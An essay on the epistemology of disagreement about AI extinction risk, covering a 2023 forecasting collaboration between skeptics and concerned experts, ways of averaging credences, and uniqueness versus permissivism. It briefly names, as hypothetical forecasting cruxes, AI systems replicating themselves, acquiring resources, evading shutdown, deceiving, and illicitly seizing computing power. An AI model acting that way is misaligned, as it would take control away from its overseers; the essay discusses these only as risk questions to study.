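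For eight weeks the skeptics and the concerned participants read, argued on a forum and met in one-to-one video calls, where the organizers asked them to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap. The skeptics' arguments contributed little to the concerned group's drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention that governments and the public were giving to AI. The participants gave these estimates in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out, and may think differently now.

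Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants gave the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought it very hard to kill everyone, and skeptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody could yet align advanced AI. However, the concerned group's list of arguments for concern opened with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the skeptics' version left it out, as a reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence of mutual understanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems about right.

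It is also unusual for either side to concede in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%. The gap would shrink to about 19 points if the answer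 were no, but grow to about 30 if it were yes, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all.

The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Very low estimates leave little room for expected movement, whatever the crux.

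### Where the two groups differed

The groups' answers were much closer on a broader question over a longer period. The researchers asked for the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a large fall in human well-being. The table gives the median answers reported by Rosenberg and colleagues. Each median comes from a separate question, so the columns don't add up exactly.

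| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The groups' medians on this question for the period before 2100 differ by a factor of about five, compared with more than 160 on existential catastrophe. Much of the original gap was therefore about how complete the disaster would be, and much of what remains is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Nobody has a record of forecasting over centuries, so the agreement on the whole period is weak evidence of what will happen, but it helps show what the groups disagree about.

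Some of the differences went beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. One concerned participant noticed that the skeptics listed the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed the things that must all go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, all five happen about 3% of the time, so the chance of extinction is about 3% on the skeptics' list and 97% on the concerned group's.

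### Splitting the difference between 0.12% and 20%

Suppose the two final medians belonged to a pair of peers who wanted to follow the equal weight view. The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. They could also average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives the geometric mean:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, a probability of about 1.7%

Both methods move the two people equally, but on different scales. The plain average moves each person by about ten percentage points, which raises the skeptic's odds about 93-fold and cuts the other person's by a little more than half. The geometric mean raises the skeptic's odds and lowers the other person's by the same factor, about 14.

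In philosophers' examples, the choice of averaging method tends to make little difference. Kelly assumes that an agnostic at 0.5 and an atheist at 0.1 should meet at the plain average, 0.3. The geometric mean of the odds would give 0.25. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean to combine forecasts of 15% and 31.5% on the METR question and got 22.2%, where the plain average would be 23.3%. But for forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, the two methods give results that differ by a factor of six.

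The plain average suits the restaurant case. If exactly one of two people has judged the evidence correctly, and you have no idea which, your credence should be halfway between theirs. With AI risk, though, both may well have misjudged it. The geometric mean has a different advantage. If both people later hear the same news and agree on its likelihood ratio, combining their opinions before or after hearing it gives the same result. The plain average does not guarantee this. But the geometric mean gives extreme confidence a lot of influence. One skeptic finished at 0.0001%, and combining that with 20% gives about 0.05%, while the plain average is still 10%. The advice to split the difference is therefore incomplete without a rule for combining the numbers, and people can reasonably disagree about which rule to use.

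### Whether the groups were peers

Under the equal weight view, two people who disagree should move toward each other's opinions only if they should count each other as peers. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the view but does not think it requires people to suspend judgment on every controversial subject. In his example, as summarized by McGlynn (2007), Ann and Beth come from opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education, but they also disagree about many related questions, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. So Ann has no reason to think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion.

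The forecasters were in a similar position. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics' median was 2%, again with no overlap. The groups also disagreed about whose opinions counted as evidence. If several prominent alignment researchers halved their p(doom)s by 2030, the concerned group would become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups "largely do not trust one another's analyses".

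Elga's point helps explain why so few people changed their minds, but it is less clear that it justifies holding firm. If economic growth is part of the same dispute, a skeptic who trusts the concerned group less because of its growth forecasts is doing much the same as a diner who trusts a friend less for not getting $43. Christensen's test requires evidence from outside the dispute, such as a forecasting record.

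Some evidence of that kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends.

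Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, neither side can dismiss the other as worse forecasters, though people who are equally good at forecasting the next three years may not be equally good at forecasting 2100.

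The AI benchmarks give skeptics a limited reason to take the experts more seriously. Faster progress than expected explains all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Faster progress also bears on only part of the dispute. In the 2023 project, the median skeptic already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. The two groups disagreed much more about what such systems would do to people.

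## Whether shared evidence leaves room for different estimates of AI risk

When the 2023 project ended, the median skeptic gave AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 20%. As odds, these are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of about 208. Suppose two people with these credences learn something that they agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by 10:

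skeptic: 1/832 × 10 ≈ 0.012, a probability of about 1.2%

concerned participant: 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, a probability of about 71%

The odds still differ by a factor of 208, and the gap in percentage points has grown from 20 to 70. If both people agree on how strong the evidence is, it never changes the ratio between their odds, though enough of it makes the ratio unimportant. A likelihood ratio of 100,000 would take both of them above 99%. Statisticians say that data this strong "wash out" the priors. Nobody has such strong evidence about AI catastrophe, so priors still matter a great deal.

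### Where a single correct prior could come from

Bayesians hold that credences must obey the laws of probability and that people must update them on new evidence by Bayes' rule. A person's prior and evidence then determine every later credence. Meacham (2013) shows in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that uniqueness also allows each person only one prior, the same one for everyone. A Bayesian who accepts uniqueness must therefore hold that, before any evidence, rationality requires one particular credence in every proposition, including propositions about machines that nobody has built.

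Defenders of uniqueness have usually tried to find this prior with an indifference principle, which tells people to divide their credence equally among possibilities when they have no reason to favor any. In Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example, this principle gives conflicting answers. A factory makes cubes up to 2 cm high, and you know nothing else about them. If you are indifferent about height, the chance that a cube is at most 1 cm high is 1/2. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 4 square centimeters, and a cube at most 1 cm high has faces of at most 1 square centimeter. If you are indifferent about area, the same chance is 1/4.

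Estimates of AI risk can also depend on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing credence equally between doom and survival gives a p(doom) of 50%. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which doom occurs only if four layers of safety fail: AI never becomes powerful enough to cause doom, society stops its development, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people manage to control it. If each layer has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

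Meacham argues that an indifference principle can treat such divisions in only three ways, all of them bad. Applying it to every division produces contradictions. Letting people choose any division permits almost any prior. Requiring one division is arbitrary without a reason to prefer it. White replies that the principle applies only where a person has no more reason to believe one possibility than another, and that this cannot be true of both height and area. But as Meacham points out, White does not say when this condition is met, so the reply leaves the prior undetermined.

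This doesn't refute uniqueness, since there may be a correct prior that nobody knows how to find. But it does mean uniqueness gives little practical help. The thesis implies that the skeptic, the concerned participant, or both are wrong, but not which.

### Rival frameworks and the same history

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that present evidence could not settle p(doom) even for a perfect reasoner. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same value on the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth is canonical even though nobody has seen such an impact, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation narrows the estimate.

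The post contrasts this with two ways of thinking about advanced AI. The first, modeled on Yudkowsky, treats a powerful system with the wrong goals as the simple, default expectation. The second, modeled on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. The post presents these as illustrations, not as accounts of what either man believes, and acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom's paper considers every p(doom) from 1% to 99%.

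The argument is that both frameworks fit the history of AI so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and everyone keeps their prior odds. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't resolve the disagreement, because what counts as simple depends on the concepts one starts with. In the mathematical theory the post uses, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its prior, so a factor of 208 corresponds to less than eight bits, about the length of one typed character. Two people could therefore follow the same rule of simplicity and still end up as far apart as the two forecasters. The length of the description needed to translate one framework into the other limits how much they can disagree.

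New evidence may even widen the disagreement. Suppose a new AI model finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. Under the first framework, this raises the estimated risk because it shows that AI's abilities are outpacing human control, while under the second it lowers the estimate because the warning will prompt governments to act. If the concerned participant's odds double and the skeptic's halve, their credences become about 33% and 0.06%, and the ratio of their odds grows from 208 to 832.

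A commenter objected that the world already contains far more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. People who argue about AI doom appeal to models of algorithms, economics and politics, which they can test against everything else they know. The author replied that if a story that ends in doom and one that ends in safety both predict everything observed so far, no amount of such data favors either.

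The views people actually hold about AI risk often predict different things well before any catastrophe, so evidence can help decide between them, even though anyone can construct two stories that match the record equally well by adding assumptions. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* describes one model in which AI improves itself so fast that doom is almost certain, and another in which progress is slow, early accidents lead to restrictions, and the chance of doom is perhaps 1%. Someone who gives the first model 20% and the second 80% has a p(doom) of about 21%. Someone who gives them 1% and 99% has a p(doom) of about 2%. Researchers can observe the pace of progress and how governments respond to accidents, and both bear on these weights.

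Disputes about what an event means can also be open to evidence. In an example from Meacham, a red light comes on. One person thinks the light means a machine is working and another thinks it means the machine is broken, so it supports opposite conclusions for them. They could look up what the light means. Similarly, people who disagree about the zero-day exploits can watch whether governments tighten the rules.

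The commenter's claim still seems too confident when applied to real forecasters. In the 2023 project, resolving even the best crux would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Someone who expects a sudden leap in AI's abilities can also say that slow progress today is compatible with a leap later, which makes slow progress weaker evidence against a leap, but still evidence.

The post also overstates its case in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. Suppose that, once AI surpasses humans, one framework gives catastrophe a 50% chance in each decade and the other gives it 1%. After five safe decades, the likelihood ratio is (0.50/0.99)⁵, or about 1/30, in favor of the 1% framework. The argument works much better for the years before dangerous systems exist, when both frameworks predict survival, but unfortunately those are also the years when an estimate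 would be most useful.

The proposed remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an early sign of catastrophe and on which way it should move their estimates. One suggested sign is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing resources by itself. This is sensible advice, and it assumes that evidence can sometimes favor one framework over another. Even where it can't, permissivism doesn't follow, because one of the two starting points may have been unreasonable from the beginning.

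### Whether the world can correct a p(doom)

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) objects to giving numerical estimates of p(doom). It contrasts them with John Graunt's 1662 estimate, based on parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children in London died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake, but a p(doom) of 30% is consistent with both survival and doom. Good forecasters earn their track records on short-range questions about events with many precedents, and extinction has none. The essay concludes that a p(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind and could match the real risk only by luck.

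One dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain, but a single outcome can count heavily against an extreme estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2035 a 99% chance and another gives it 1%. If 2035 passes without extinction, the second forecaster will have given that outcome 99 times as much probability as the first. Only high estimates can be corrected this way, because nobody would survive an extinction to revise the low ones.

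The Cosmos Institute accepts that researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes AI systems deceptive, but objects that no model connects those results to a figure like 15% for extinction. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, though the results are still relevant to the estimate. Someone worried mainly about deceptive AI should worry less if deception proves easy to detect and remove, even if nobody can say exactly how much less.

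The essay claims that no principled method can decide between a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50%, because both are coherent. This is its weakest step, since it follows only if coherence is the sole standard for credences, which defenders of uniqueness and most permissivists deny. The essay's own example also counts against it. It imagines cardiologists who look at the same scans and give chances of heart failure from 0.1% to 99%, and it suggests that something is wrong with some of the cardiologists' reasoning. Readers can make that judgment without knowing whether the patient's heart fails, so it must rest on how well the estimates fit the scans.

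### Ignorance and ranges

Perhaps the trouble is that one number has to express both how the evidence leans and how much of it there is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the two using a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could have stars too, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you estimate the probability from the sides you have seen, it is 1/3.

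For AI risk, Lohn divides an opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. *C* is the Belief in catastrophe, and

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

plausibility = *C* + *I*

Lohn applies this to the initial medians of the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project, and finds values that give both groups the same Belief:

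| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

With these values, the groups agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the groups' arguments suggest they differ on the case for catastrophe too.

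The probabilities in the table depend heavily on the formula. It leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the unseen sides of the die have stars in the same proportion as the seen ones. If the ignorance is instead split equally between catastrophe and safety, the skeptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's 50%. The groups then differ by a factor of 2 rather than 250, on the same evidence. Getting a probability from such a triplet requires an assumption about the unseen part, which is again the problem of choosing a prior.

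Lohn's methods for combining experts are similarly sensitive. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming. It is also a good reason to ask experts how strong they think the evidence is on each side, since "15%" could reflect either kind of opinion.

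We may know less about AI than about the die in the example, which we at least know has six sides. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "deep ambiguity" for risks that analysts have not thought of. It proposes that one group invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and another independently estimate their probability and damage.

Dogramaci and Horowitz point out that the one rational attitude may itself be a range. If that range were 0.12% to 20%, the skeptic and the concerned participant would both have made the same mistake of picking a single point in it. The argument about non-canonical probabilities fits this view at least as well as it fits permissivism, because its conclusion is that the evidence confines p(doom) to a range without fixing a value.

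A range is probably a more honest report of what the evidence supports, but it needs endpoints. If it includes every credence between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence can narrow it, because some priors in it will always be too extreme for that evidence to move much. If it stops at 20%, someone can ask why it doesn't stop at 25%, which resembles White's complaint that permissivists' opinions are arbitrary. A range can also be hard to act on. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if p(doom) is above 5%. Two officials who accept the range from 0.12% to 20% could make opposite decisions about it without either misreading the evidence.

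### What permissivism still rules out

Even the most permissive Bayesian requires credences to be coherent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out how two of them must fit together. Let *C* now stand for a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *E* for an existential outcome, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

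Someone who gives the catastrophe a 30% chance, and humanity a 50% chance of recovering from it, must give existential outcomes at least a 15% chance. The total could be higher, since people might also lose control of their future gradually, without any such catastrophe. If that person gave a p(doom) of 5% for existential outcomes, they would contradict themselves.

Certainty is a different kind of mistake, because no evidence can change a p(doom) of 0% or 100%. The Cosmos Institute reports that the investor Marc Andreessen puts p(doom) at 0%, a figure the institute calls logically impossible. The figure is coherent, but odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. Someone who really had that credence could watch an AI takeover in progress without raising their estimate.

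Extreme permissive Bayesians, who accept every coherent prior, have no grounds for criticizing an estimate of either 0.12% or 20%. Moderate ones can add rules beyond coherence. Meacham thinks the most secure of these is that a person who knows only that an event has a 50% chance should have a credence of 0.5 in it. Moderate permissivists can also reject a prior that leads someone who has seen only green emeralds to expect blue ones from next year on. But such rules still permit many priors, and they don't obviously exclude either estimate.

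Permissivists can also criticize how people change their minds. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might have after a test, weighted by how probable each result is. Suppose your p(doom) is 20%, and you think an AI system has an even chance of passing a safety test. If a fail would raise your p(doom) to 30%, a pass must lower it to 10%, because

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

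This rule excludes some common ways of arguing about AI. A pessimist can't become more worried both when a model behaves badly and when it behaves well, on the grounds that a well-behaved model must be hiding something. An optimist who finds the zero-day exploits reassuring, because governments will now act, has to find it somewhat alarming when a model finds none. People who expect next year's news to make them more worried on average should already be more worried.

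People also make mistakes when they ignore how arguments reached them. Those who find AI risk far-fetched seldom spend years writing rebuttals, while those who find it convincing sometimes make it their career. A newcomer may therefore meet more and better arguments for concern than against it, even if the reasons on each side are equally good. In a university department where everyone thinks the subject is silly, the newcomer may mostly hear arguments against concern. Under Bayes' rule, the effect of hearing an argument should depend on how much more probable it is that someone would have heard it if the risk is high than if it is low. Someone who hears five impressive arguments for concern and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 will multiply their odds by 32. If advocates would have produced five equally impressive arguments whether the risk is high or low, the correct factor is close to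 1.

Selection alone doesn't show that a view is wrong, since people also devote careers to an argument because it is good. It also doesn't easily explain the whole gap in the 2023 project, where each side spent weeks hearing the other's case. But few of the skeptics were domain experts, and there may be a better case against high estimates that nobody has yet spent years working out.
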